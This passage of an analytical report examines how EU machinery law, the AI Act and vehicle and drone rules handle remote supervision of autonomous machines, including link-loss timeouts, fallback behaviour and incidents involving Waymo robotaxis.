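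Section 1.2.6 also covers what happens when the link returns. A supervisor might press "start" during a dropout, get no response and send a mechanic to look at the truck. If the network stores the command and delivers it a minute later, the truck could move off with the mechanic in front of it. Start commands should therefore expire after a second or two. A video delay that varies, for example between 0.1 and 2 seconds, is also dangerous because the supervisor cannot tell how old the picture is. Each image should carry a time stamp that the console checks.

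Under the same section, protective devices must either remain fully effective during an interruption or give a stop command. If the truck's person detector ran in a distant data centre, every dropout would disable it and force the truck to stop. Section 3.3 does not expressly require the computer to be on the vehicle, but it does require the control system to perform its safety functions by itself, and a detector that needs the network could hardly meet that requirement. In practice, AI that performs a safety function on an autonomous machine therefore has to be edge AI.

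Section 3.3.3 contains the only explicit timeout, but the manufacturer sets its length. A remote-controlled machine must also stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if the machine receives a stop signal or detects a fault in a safety-related part. These rules would apply to the truck only in a joystick mode. In autonomous mode, the truck must work inside a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles. It may need both, depending on the risk assessment.

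Section 3.2.4 requires the supervisor to receive information that gives "a complete and accurate view" of the truck's operation, movement and safe positioning, and that alerts the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations requiring intervention. A weak link may still carry short commands after the video has failed. On any sensible reading of the section, the supervisor could then stop the truck but not restart it, because starting requires a view of the truck and its working area.

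### Whether a brief dropout makes the function inactive

The last sentence of section 3.2.4 is the strictest because it bars the machine from operating unless the supervisory function is active. The Regulation does not define "active", and the Commission's guide does not yet explain it. In April 2026, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026), the responsible subgroup planned to turn to autonomous mobile machines only after dealing with overhead power lines. IBF Solutions reports that the expert group approved four other chapters on 5 November. One of them covers section 1.2.1, but only the points on logs and on outside influences such as cyberattacks, not the sentence on wireless failure.

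The finished guide will not be binding either. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) records that the guide will offer examples and best practices, while binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice.

On a strict reading, the supervisory function becomes inactive as soon as one message is lost. The Regulation defines the function as surveillance through a device that allows the supervisor to receive information or alerts and give limited orders, and the device allows neither during a dropout. The truck would then have to stop even for a gap of a tenth of a second, and no wireless network is reliable enough to avoid such gaps.

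Other provisions suggest that some loss of connection is acceptable. The definition calls the surveillance "remote non permanent", and an autonomous machine is defined as one that ensures its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. Section 3.3.3 allows even a remote-controlled machine, which depends on its driver for every movement, to continue for a specified time without a signal, which suggests that the truck should be allowed at least as much.

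"Non permanent" supervision means that a person need not watch constantly. It still requires a link, because a supervisor can look away from the screen only if an alert can call them back, and no alert can arrive during a dropout. A truck that works behind a warehouse for ten minutes without a signal has no active supervisory function in any useful sense during that time.

The most defensible reading is that the function stays active during a connection gap until it reaches a time limit that the manufacturer has specified and justified in the risk assessment, after which the truck must stop. Planning a route through a known dead spot is harder to justify than allowing for a random dropout of the same length, because the manufacturer knows beforehand that nobody will be able to intervene there.

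Manufacturers might also appeal to a general principle in the Regulation that if the state of the art makes a requirement's objectives impossible to meet, the machine must come as close to them as possible. Industry associations cited this principle at the 2025 meeting when discussing overhead power lines. The argument is weak for a lost connection because a truck can always stop.

The phrase "where relevant" also limits the duty. It presumably exempts machines whose hazards remote supervision would not reduce, such as a small transport robot in a locked hall. CEN's webinar answers omit the phrase and state that autonomous mobile machinery "must have a supervisory function", but the legal text prevails.

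The exemption gives manufacturers whose customers have poor networks an incentive to decide that supervision isn't relevant. A machine that needs a supervisory function must stop when that function is inactive, but an exempt machine may keep running without a link. The risk assessment should have to show that the fence or the onboard protection deals with every hazard a supervisor would otherwise handle. For example, the yard truck would fail that test if its maker relied on the supervisor to keep it out of closed aisles. The delegated acts may also narrow the exemption, since they must reflect Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight without a "where relevant" condition.

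### Four ways to oversee a poorly connected device

**A person beside the device** can oversee it without a network. With a stop button and a local display, this person can do most of what Article 14(4) describes. However, this means paying one worker per machine, and the worker has to be close to the hazard.

With **operation only while connected**, a person oversees the device remotely, and the device stops when the link fails. This suits devices that are safe when stopped and have good coverage.

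**Limited autonomy after link loss** lets the device keep operating within limits on time, area or task. The truck might drive for another 30 seconds, stay inside one fenced lane, or finish parking a trailer without fetching the next one. A time limit is the easiest to enforce because the safety controller needs only a clock. An area limit requires knowing the truck's position. A task limit relies on the driving software to detect that the task is over, so it needs a time limit as a backup.

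**Later review of stored records** means that nobody watches live. The device saves its data, and someone examines it after the next upload.

The table matches the designs to the five abilities in Article 14(4).

| Ability | Person beside the device | Only while connected | Limited autonomy | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Yes, with a display of the device's internal state | Yes | Until the link drops | Past behaviour only |
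| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Through training | Through training | Through training | Through training; records may also expose the bias |
| (c) Interpret the output | Yes | Yes | Live until the link drops, then afterwards | Yes, with more time |
| (d) Decide not to use, or override | Yes | Yes, and the device stops if the link fails | Only in advance, by setting the limits | Future use only |
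| (e) Intervene or stop | Yes | Yes, with an automatic stop as backup | Only with a local button and someone near it | No |

Later review does not satisfy point (e), because a stop has to reach the device while it is still moving. A reviewer learns of the movement after it has ended and can only prevent the next one. Faster uploads would solve this only if someone could in effect watch live and had a way to send a command.

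More wrong decisions also accumulate when reviews are further apart. The previous calculations assumed 1,000 driving decisions a day, one of them wrong. If the yard uploads its records every five working days, the truck will on average make five wrong decisions before anyone can examine the first.

Review is still useful alongside the other designs. It can show that a truck loses its link at the same corner every afternoon, or that its near misses happen during dropouts. Review might be enough on its own for a device whose errors cause no harm before the next review, but few high-risk products fit that description.

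Limited autonomy is the hardest of the four to assess. While the link is down, the overseer controls the device only through limits set earlier and lacks the ability to monitor and step in that Baum and Laux require. The design is therefore harder to defend the longer the disconnection lasts. Five seconds between two supervised periods is plausible, but an hour is unsupervised operation, and the maker then has to show that the device needs no live supervision.

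### Setting a watchdog timer for the truck

A device that is allowed to operate only while connected needs a way to detect when the link is lost, usually a watchdog timer. Suppose the supervisor's console sends the truck a short message every 0.1 seconds. Each valid message resets a timer in the truck's safety controller. If the timer reaches its limit, the controller applies the brakes without waiting for the driving computer.

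The truck can test the connection by sending a numbered status message and having the console return the latest number. The truck resets its timer only when a recent number comes back, which shows that the connection works in both directions. If the truck relied on a message from the nearest radio mast instead, it would drive on while the console was frozen. If it relied on a one-way message from the console, it would not notice that its video was no longer reaching the supervisor. A returned number doesn't prove that a person is at the console, so the console also needs a way for supervisors to sign off when they leave.

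The distance the truck covers after the last valid signal is:

distance = speed × (timeout + reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At the assumed speed of 2 m/s, braking rate of 2 m/s² and control reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a truck with a 0.5-second timeout travels 2 × 0.7 + 1 = 2.4 metres between losing the connection and stopping. With a 2-second timeout, it travels 2 × 2.2 + 1 = 5.4 metres.

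Both distances are shorter than the 6.4 metres for a supervisor with a perfect connection. If someone steps out at the moment the link drops, even the truck with the 2-second timeout stops a metre shorter than it would have under that supervisor. The onboard detector also keeps working throughout.

A long timeout does more harm if the supervisor has already seen the danger but the dropout blocks the stop command. The truck then continues at full speed until the timer runs out, so it travels up to 1 metre beyond the usual 6.4 metres with the short timeout and up to 4 metres beyond with the long one.

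The timeout can also cause needless stops. With a message every 0.1 seconds, a 0.5-second timeout tolerates four missing messages in a row. If the network lost one message in ten at random, five in a row would go missing about once every three hours. But real losses come in clusters, for instance when a trailer blocks the signal. The next table assumes 100 dropouts per truck in an eight-hour shift, with lengths that average 0.5 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, so short ones are common and long ones rare.

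| Timeout | Distance after the last signal | Most that a lost stop command adds | Stops per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.4 m | 1 m | 37 |
| 1 s | 3.4 m | 2 m | 14 |
| 2 s | 5.4 m | 4 m | 2 |
| 5 s | 11.4 m | 10 m | Almost none |

Thirty-seven stops a shift would be a nuisance with one truck, but unworkable with a fleet of twelve. If each restart took a supervisor two minutes, the fleet would create 110 minutes of work every hour, compared with about five and a half minutes under the 2-second timeout. Staff at a yard with the shorter setting would soon look for someone willing to disable the timer.

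Automatic restarts would remove most of that work, and section 1.2.3 allows them where they create no hazard. The truck could start moving again once the link has been stable for a few seconds and its sensors show a clear path. After a longer loss of connection, a supervisor should look before the truck restarts, because people may have walked up to it thinking it had broken down.

The truck can also react in two stages, for example by slowing to 1 m/s after 0.5 seconds without a signal and stopping after 2 seconds. It then covers 1.4 metres before it begins to slow, 0.75 metres while slowing, 1 metre at the lower speed and 0.25 metres in the final braking. The total is 3.4 metres, the same as with a single 1-second timeout, but the truck makes only two full stops a shift. The other 35 dropouts of more than half a second only slow it down. For the assumed yard, this is better than a single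 timeout of either 0.5 or 2 seconds.

Changing the timeout does not fix a dead spot. If a stack of containers blocks the signal along ten metres of the route, a truck with either timeout stops inside the dead spot, where the link may never return, and someone has to walk over and move it. The yard could install another antenna, reroute the trucks, or store a coverage map on each truck so that it halts before the gap.

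A second radio on a different network would prevent many stops without lengthening the timeout. If each network is unavailable 2% of the time, or nearly ten minutes in an eight-hour shift, and the two fail independently, both would be down at once for only about 12 seconds per shift. But the same containers may block both signals, so the yard should measure how often both fail together before relying on the second radio.

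### Protecting the link from interference

An attacker who can imitate the console could start the truck, and one who can record and replay its messages could keep resetting the watchdog timer after the real link is lost. The truck should therefore check each message for a cryptographic code that only the console can produce and a number that never repeats. If either check fails, the truck should treat the message as missing, so that the timer eventually stops it. Jamming the radio would then also stop the truck, which is expensive for the yard but usually safe.

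The law covers both kinds of attack. Under Section 1.1.9, a remote device communicating with the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, and hardware carrying safety-critical signals must be adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts. The planned standard for these rules, EN 50742, had a target publication date of October 2026, according to the April 2026 minutes of the European Commission's expert group. Many position papers had included requests for a delay so that the rules would align with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, but the Commission did not foresee a delay.

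### A robot in an open field

Field robots tow implements, hoe, weed or spray individual plants, according to KANBrief's *Driverless* (2025). They often work far from the farmhouse, where mobile coverage may be poor. heise online's *Self-driving machines in agriculture* reports that German road traffic law has provisions for highly and fully automated driving, but no similar provisions exist for machines working in fields, which come under EU machinery law.

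Access to a field is also harder to control than access to a yard. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, points out in its position paper *Sicherheit von hochautomatisierten, fahrerlosen mobilen Landmaschinen* (2025) that the danger zones of these machines are generally open to the public. A walker can cross the field, or another vehicle can drive into the robot's working area. KAN therefore wants person detection to cover children and people with a limited ability to react, and tests to include standing, kneeling and lying figures in everyday clothes. It considers current assistance systems, which help an operator notice people nearby, not safe enough for this purpose.

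Suppose a weeding robot travels at 1 m/s along 200-metre rows and the link drops at the start of a row. (These figures are also assumed.)

Stationing a worker beside the machine would solve the connection problem but give up part of the safety benefit. KAN reports that at least half of all accidents with operator-driven farm machines happen while people climb on or off. A worker on foot would avoid that risk but still spend the day near the moving tools.

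For now, the safest choice is to let the machine operate only while it is connected. A weeding robot standing still in a field endangers hardly anyone, as long as its tools stop too. A sprayer must also close its nozzles, because the Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent losses while the application function is stopped. If the robot stops several times a day, the farmer has to improve the signal coverage or accept the lost work.

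Limited autonomy would let the robot take up to 200 seconds to finish its row. During that time, its own detector would be the only protection for a child who wandered into the crop. If the detector is good enough for that, live supervision adds little protection against sudden hazards, and the maker could argue that the robot need not stop as soon as it loses the link. Otherwise, 200 seconds is far too long. By KAN's standard, a maker who relies on today's assistance systems cannot justify limited autonomy.

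The area limit may also fail when the link is lost. Many field machines receive corrections to their satellite position over the mobile network, and without these corrections their position estimates gradually become less accurate. A robot that works beside a footpath should therefore use a wider safety margin after losing the link, or stop when it can no longer determine which side of the boundary it is on.

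KAN adds that a towing machine should not set off if it cannot reliably recognise the combination of vehicle and implement. This condition also applies when the link is down. A robot that relies on a remote supervisor to confirm which implement is attached could not recognise the combination offline.

Standards give only general help so far. BSI's *Agricultural machinery and tractors*, the first part of ISO 18497, sets out design principles for autonomous farm machines and is meant to help in writing more specific requirements, so a maker will still have to justify its own timeout. According to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a meeting summary from the construction equipment industry, older standards with gaps on new topics such as autonomous behaviour will still be cited under the Regulation, but with restrictions. Following one of these standards would not give a presumption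 of conformity on the restricted points.

### A loader in an underground mine

Rock blocks radio signals, so an underground vehicle may lose its link at every bend, but the mine can keep people out. A sealed production tunnel where a driverless loader carries ore fits the class of closed areas without access in *Automatisiert fahrende Fahrzeuge in betrieblichen Bereichen* (2026), DGUV's guidance on driverless vehicles at company sites. DGUV requires barriers that reliably keep people out and doors that act on the vehicles' controls when opened. By contrast, it treats farmland like an area open to the public.

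The barrier replaces much of the supervisor's work, but it may depend on the same radio as the console. If it does, and someone opens the gate during a dropout, the stop signal cannot reach the loader. The loader therefore needs a watchdog for the gate's signal as well as the console's.

For example, a loader might travel at 4 m/s, brake at 2 m/s², and have a timeout of 0.5 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If the signal fails just as the gate opens, the loader travels another 6.8 metres and stops after 2.7 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.3 metres in that time, so the gate must be more than 4.3 metres from the loader's route, with a margin for someone who runs. With a 5-second timeout, the minimum distance before adding that margin would be 11.5 metres.

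Stopping can cause problems underground that it doesn't cause in a field. A loader that halts in a dead spot may block the tunnel until someone goes in to fetch it, possibly under an unsecured roof. The recovery crew would be safer if the loader drove on to a protected bay.

That is limited autonomy, and whether it is acceptable depends on the gate. A lock that keeps the gate closed until the loader confirms it has stopped would protect people outside. But DGUV also requires every door to work as an escape door, so anyone inside must be able to open it. The Regulation also requires the hazardous functions to stop if a component of an interlocked gate fails. If the radio counts as such a component, the loader must stop when it loses the connection. The mine could avoid this conflict by running the gate signal through a cable to short-range transmitters along the route, so that it still reaches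 the loader if the main network fails.

ISO 17757, the international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, applies on the surface and underground. It covers the machines and their supporting systems and infrastructure. That is the right scope for this case, because a manufacturer who tested only the loader would not discover that the gate relied on the radio.

DGUV accepts that direct or remote intervention may be necessary where technical protection isn't sufficient. It also requires a vehicle to detect by itself when its automated driving function or a relevant system has failed, and to enter a safe state. In a mine with poor coverage, remote intervention will often be unavailable when it is needed. The operator should therefore rely on the gate and the watchdog to protect people, and use remote intervention to recover a stopped loader and check the tunnel before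 a restart.

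## Remote supervision of road vehicles and aircraft

A mine operator can lock people out of the tunnel where a driverless loader works, but nobody can close off a public street or open airspace in the same way. The rules for cars and aircraft therefore depend more on what the vehicle does when the person responsible for it is slow, wrong or out of contact.

### How the AI Act reaches cars and aircraft

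Cars and aircraft are Section B products, so Article 14 does not bind their providers directly. Both already had approval systems in which a public authority certifies a design before sale and international agreements set many of the technical rules. EU lawmakers did not want to add a second system. When they extended the aviation provisions in July 2026, they specified that the AI requirements must not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and assessment procedures.

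The AI Act therefore requires the Commission to take the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes technical rules for AI safety components in these sectors. The Omnibus inserted this clause into seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces these articles, which cover matters such as aircrew, air operations and aerodromes.

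This instruction is weaker than the one for machinery, whose law must reflect the AI requirements by a fixed date. The aviation clause has no deadline, and the Commission could take a requirement into account and still decide that existing rules are enough. In practice, the oversight duties for cars and drones come from sector rules, many of which are older than the AI Act.

### Three different jobs

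People often describe anyone who helps a self-driving vehicle as its remote operator, but the rules treat three jobs differently.

| Job | Who drives | Effect of a slow or broken link |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who must take over | The system, until the driver responds to its request | None, because the driver is in the car |
| Remote driver | The person | The vehicle loses its driver and has to stop itself |
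| Remote adviser | The system | The vehicle waits or pulls over if it needs an answer |

US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies what role their remote staff play. According to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, nearly all described them as advisers. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. None of the seven would disclose how often staff intervene.

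Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which matters much more to someone steering it remotely than to an adviser whose car stands still until the answer arrives. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote advice. The main risk with advice is that it goes out of date, for example if a cyclist arrives after the adviser has looked, so the car has to check the scene again before it moves.

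### Handing control back to a driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the driver does something else. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

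The driver can override the system at any time. When the system approaches a situation it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. According to the introduction to the Regulation, reproduced by MarkLines, the car must then immediately suspend any film or game on its own displays. The demand must become more insistent within four seconds.

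If the driver still does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, although a severe fault can justify starting sooner. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s².

A car travelling at 130 km/h would cover 361 metres in those ten seconds, then another 163 metres while braking. The system therefore has to recognise most problems more than half a kilometre ahead. Ten seconds is within the range that the takeover experiments support, but some drivers need longer, and for them the Regulation requires the car to stop by itself.

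The system also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It monitors whether the driver is in the seat, has the belt fastened and shows signs of being available, such as blinking or moving their head. If those signs disappear, it warns the driver and demands a takeover within 15 seconds. A similar check on the yard truck's supervisor would be more reliable than expecting supervisors to sign off whenever they leave the console.

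When a collision is imminent, however, the system must brake or steer without waiting for the driver. Vehicle regulators have thus accepted that people can oversee an automated system without reviewing its emergency braking, which supports reading Article 14 the same way.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed cars without a driver in approved operating areas since July 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires each car to have a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person. The supervisor does not drive the car and does not watch it continuously. When the car needs a decision, it must signal the supervisor early enough for them to make one.

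The supervisor has two main powers: deactivating the driving function and approving manoeuvres. The supervisor can deactivate the function at any time, which makes the car enter a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill in the safest available place. If a manoeuvre needs approval, for example because a delivery van blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must first stop safely, then propose a way round and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it.

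Under the German rule, the car must refuse any manoeuvre specified by the supervisor that would endanger people, and enter a minimal risk condition instead. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override the system, but the German rule also limits what the overseer can make the system do. Machinery law limits the yard truck's supervisor in a similar way.

If the radio link breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it, the car must put itself in a minimal risk condition. The Act does not specify how many seconds without a signal count as a break, so a German manufacturer has to justify its timeout, much as the truck maker does.

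A 2022 ordinance required a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, vehicle or electrical engineering, together with training and a driving licence for the type of vehicle. These qualifications are far more specific than the "necessary competence" in Article 26 of the AI Act. It is unclear whether they are the right ones, because a bus driver may understand a sensor fault less well than an engineer but be quicker to see that a crowd is about to step into the road.

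A separate German ordinance covers remote driving and took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. Regulating remote driving separately from technical supervision makes sense because a remote driver needs a continuous, fast video link, while a technical supervisor mostly deals with a stationary car.

### EU and UN approval of driverless vehicles

The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles are in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. As adopted, they covered only small series of up to 1,500 cars of one type per year, and three uses: driving in a predefined area, driving between fixed points, and automated parking. In March 2025 the Commission announced plans to widen them.

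The Regulation calls the remote adviser a "remote intervention operator" and states that this person does not drive. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle may set off again only once its own checks, the operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. The rules let the manufacturer decide whether its safety concept needs a remote operator, but the manufacturer must then show that the concept works.

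On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved a broader set of rules, which is close to taking effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of the texts, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light vehicles. It requires a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the test as whether the system poses an unreasonable risk.

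The Regulation has not yet been adopted, although some headlines say it has. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the participating countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

The text contains little on remote staff. According to a proposal for the next version, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the current text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". The proposal would have the drafters distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Until they do, one manufacturer's safety case may use "assistance" to mean answering a question and another's may use it to mean choosing the car's path, even though the two jobs require different training and different links.

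### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put its traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But the cars sometimes requested a "confirmation check" from remote staff first, a precaution dating from the company's early days. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for a response and added to the congestion.

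City officials described more serious consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

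The company's staffing helps to explain the backlog. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. If each request took an assumed 30 seconds, the 70 staff could answer 140 a minute. If 1,500 cars each sent a request every ten minutes, staff would receive 150 a minute, and the queue would grow until the power came back, even if no car in any other city needed help.

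According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. An adviser who sees a request from only one car at a time cannot easily work out that order. The yard operator would face the same problem if several trucks stopped nose to tail in one aisle.

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This useful distinction is hard to draw here because Waymo's engineers had decided when a car should send a request for help, which determined how many staff the company would need in a power cut.

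Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars requested remote help. It gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". It also revised its emergency procedures, trained its hotline staff further and began to sort problems by urgency. At the hearing, its representatives would not give the ratio of remote staff to operating cars or say when capacity would increase.

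Reducing the number of requests was probably right, since a car that can safely cross a junction gains little from a person's approval and may block an ambulance while it waits. But it also removes a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars' own decisions at dark signals are good enough. The cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, which is encouraging, but Waymo's account does not separate the crossings that staff confirmed from those the cars made alone.

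California has since given some authority to people outside the company. Sierra Daily News reports that the state's new rules let local emergency officials declare a temporary no-entry zone. Driverless cars already inside must leave, and others must stay out. Article 14 does not mention this kind of override, which a fire or police service exercises over a whole fleet. The rules also set standards for remote staff.

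### When the adviser is wrong or nobody asks

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then prompted a remote adviser to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the adviser answered "No" although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

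In this case, the vehicle was safe until a person intervened. Waymo and the other companies that answered Markey emphasised that their cars can reject advice. But a car can reject an answer only if it has better information, and this one had requested advice because its own assessment was uncertain. The German duty to refuse dangerous manoeuvres might not have helped for the same reason. It would be safer if the car kept waiting after a single "yes" but needed a second adviser or a clear camera view of the bus's lights before acting on a "no".

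Markey's office asks whether the adviser lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. The investigation continues, but neither explanation looks likely. The adviser was in Michigan, and the licence problem the senator identified concerns Waymo's overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter when the car and bus were both stationary.

Remote staff can also help after an accident. When a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, it braked and stopped by itself. The NTSB reports that a remote adviser then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The adviser could not have prevented the collision but had time to respond to it.

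The freeway incidents in the autumn of 2026 were a different kind of failure. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the DMV acted because the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, most recently when three entered a closure on Route 101, and because one had apparently tried to get round a highway patrol traffic break. In a traffic break, officers hold traffic behind their cars while someone clears the road.

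Waymo had already issued a software recall in June after 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May, according to Curry (2026) in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. In November the company paused freeway rides in its other markets as well, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The department's stated grounds concern what the cars did. They include no criticism of remote assistance and do not establish whether any car asked for advice before entering a closure. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that, at the traffic break, the car edged towards a gap near the patrol cars, hesitated, and rejoined the queue after officers closed the gap. The hesitation is equally consistent with a request for help and with the car working alone.

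The incidents expose a limit of the adviser's job. Waymo's staff respond only when a car sends a request, and a car that classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence won't send one. A company can reduce this risk with an independent rule that raises the alarm, for instance when a car's position falls inside a closure published by the road authority, but hiring more advisers would not help.

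### Drones that lose their link

Aviation regulators have long had to plan for lost links, because most drones cannot simply stop where they are. A multicopter can hover only until its battery runs down, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air.

A typical lost-link procedure has several steps. The drone waits briefly for the signal to return, climbs to a height that clears nearby obstacles, flies home or to another chosen site, and lands. The pilot sets the height and the site before take-off. Suppose a drone is 3 km from home and flies at 15 m/s. It needs 200 seconds to return in still air, but 300 seconds against a wind of 5 m/s. If its battery will last another 250 seconds, "return home" is the wrong plan and the drone needs a closer landing site. (All these figures are assumed.)

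Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945 requires most of the standard drone classes to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. Drones in classes C5 and C6, which are meant for riskier flights, must also warn the pilot when the link is likely to fail and again when it has failed, and must have a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight controls. This independence requirement is the aviation counterpart of keeping the AI model out of the truck's stop path, and it is more explicit than anything in the Machinery Regulation.

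EU law defines an autonomous drone operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds that a flight does not become autonomous merely because the link has failed or the pilot has started an emergency procedure. Under this approach, the type of operation depends on whether the flight was planned with a means of intervention, and an unplanned gap with a prepared response does not change it. The Machinery Regulation leaves open whether a supervisory function is still "active" during a dropout, and the aviation approach offers a sensible answer.

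The US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, put more of the duty on the pilot. The pilot must check before each flight that the control link works, and must ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason. The rules do not prescribe a lost-link manoeuvre, so the drone may hover, land or return if that is safe in the circumstances. For larger drones in controlled airspace, transponder code 7400 signals to US air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost the link, so they can keep other aircraft away from the route the drone will follow.

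Part 107 also limits each pilot to one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, under which companies would rely on more automation and on staff who coordinate flights. Drone operators would then have an arrangement closer to Waymo's and face the same staffing problem.

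### Grading AI by the authority left to people

EASA also has a scale for AI in aviation generally, including cockpit assistants and air traffic tools. The version in its 2024 concept paper has six grades.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under the person's direction | Full |
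| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the person steps in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

A tool that highlights another aircraft on a controller's screen would be level 1A, and one that recommends a new heading would be level 1B. A tool that also sent the heading to the aircraft, while the controller only watched for mistakes, would be level 2B.

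In November 2025 EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, partly to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation. It sets out how developers should assure the quality of their data and models and how they should design systems for the people who use them. The proposal is limited to levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to specific fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

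The yard truck resembles level 2B if its supervisor watches it constantly, but 3A if the supervisor looks up only when an alert sounds, which machinery law permits. Machinery law therefore already covers a kind of AI that leaves people less authority than the kinds the aviation regulator has started with.

The scale is helpful because it requires developers to state who decides what, so the demands on the design can rise with the level. It does not measure whether the person has time to use their authority. A supervisor with 0.3 seconds to prevent a collision would be classed as having partial authority but could not use it in time. The scale also does not fit Waymo's advisers neatly, since the car requests their advice but makes the final decision.

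### Answers to questions that Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 has to cover recruitment software as well as moving machines, so it contains no times, distances or staffing levels. The vehicle and aviation rules specify several of these.

| Question | Answer in a sector rule |
|---|---|
| How long does the person have to respond? | Normally at least ten seconds under UN Regulation 157 |
| What happens if nobody responds? | The car stops itself |
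| What happens if the link fails? | A German driverless car enters a minimal risk condition; an EU drone recovers the link or ends the flight |
| May the machine refuse an order? | A German driverless car must refuse a dangerous manoeuvre |
| What qualifications does the overseer need? | A technical qualification, training and a driving licence in Germany |
| How many machines may one person oversee? | One small drone in the United States, without a waiver |

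The first three answers would also work well for the truck. Each specifies what the machine does when the person fails. The drafters of the delegated acts for machinery could require the same without setting any numbers themselves, by making every manufacturer state and justify a response time, a link timeout and a fallback.

The rules are least detailed for remote advisers, the fastest-growing remote supervision job on the roads. Neither the German Act nor the EU's approval rules limit how many cars an adviser may handle or how long they may take to answer. The United States has no federal standard for them either. In July 2026, its road safety regulator opened a consultation on updating its guidance for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists the guidance as voluntary and the consultation as open for comments until July 2027.

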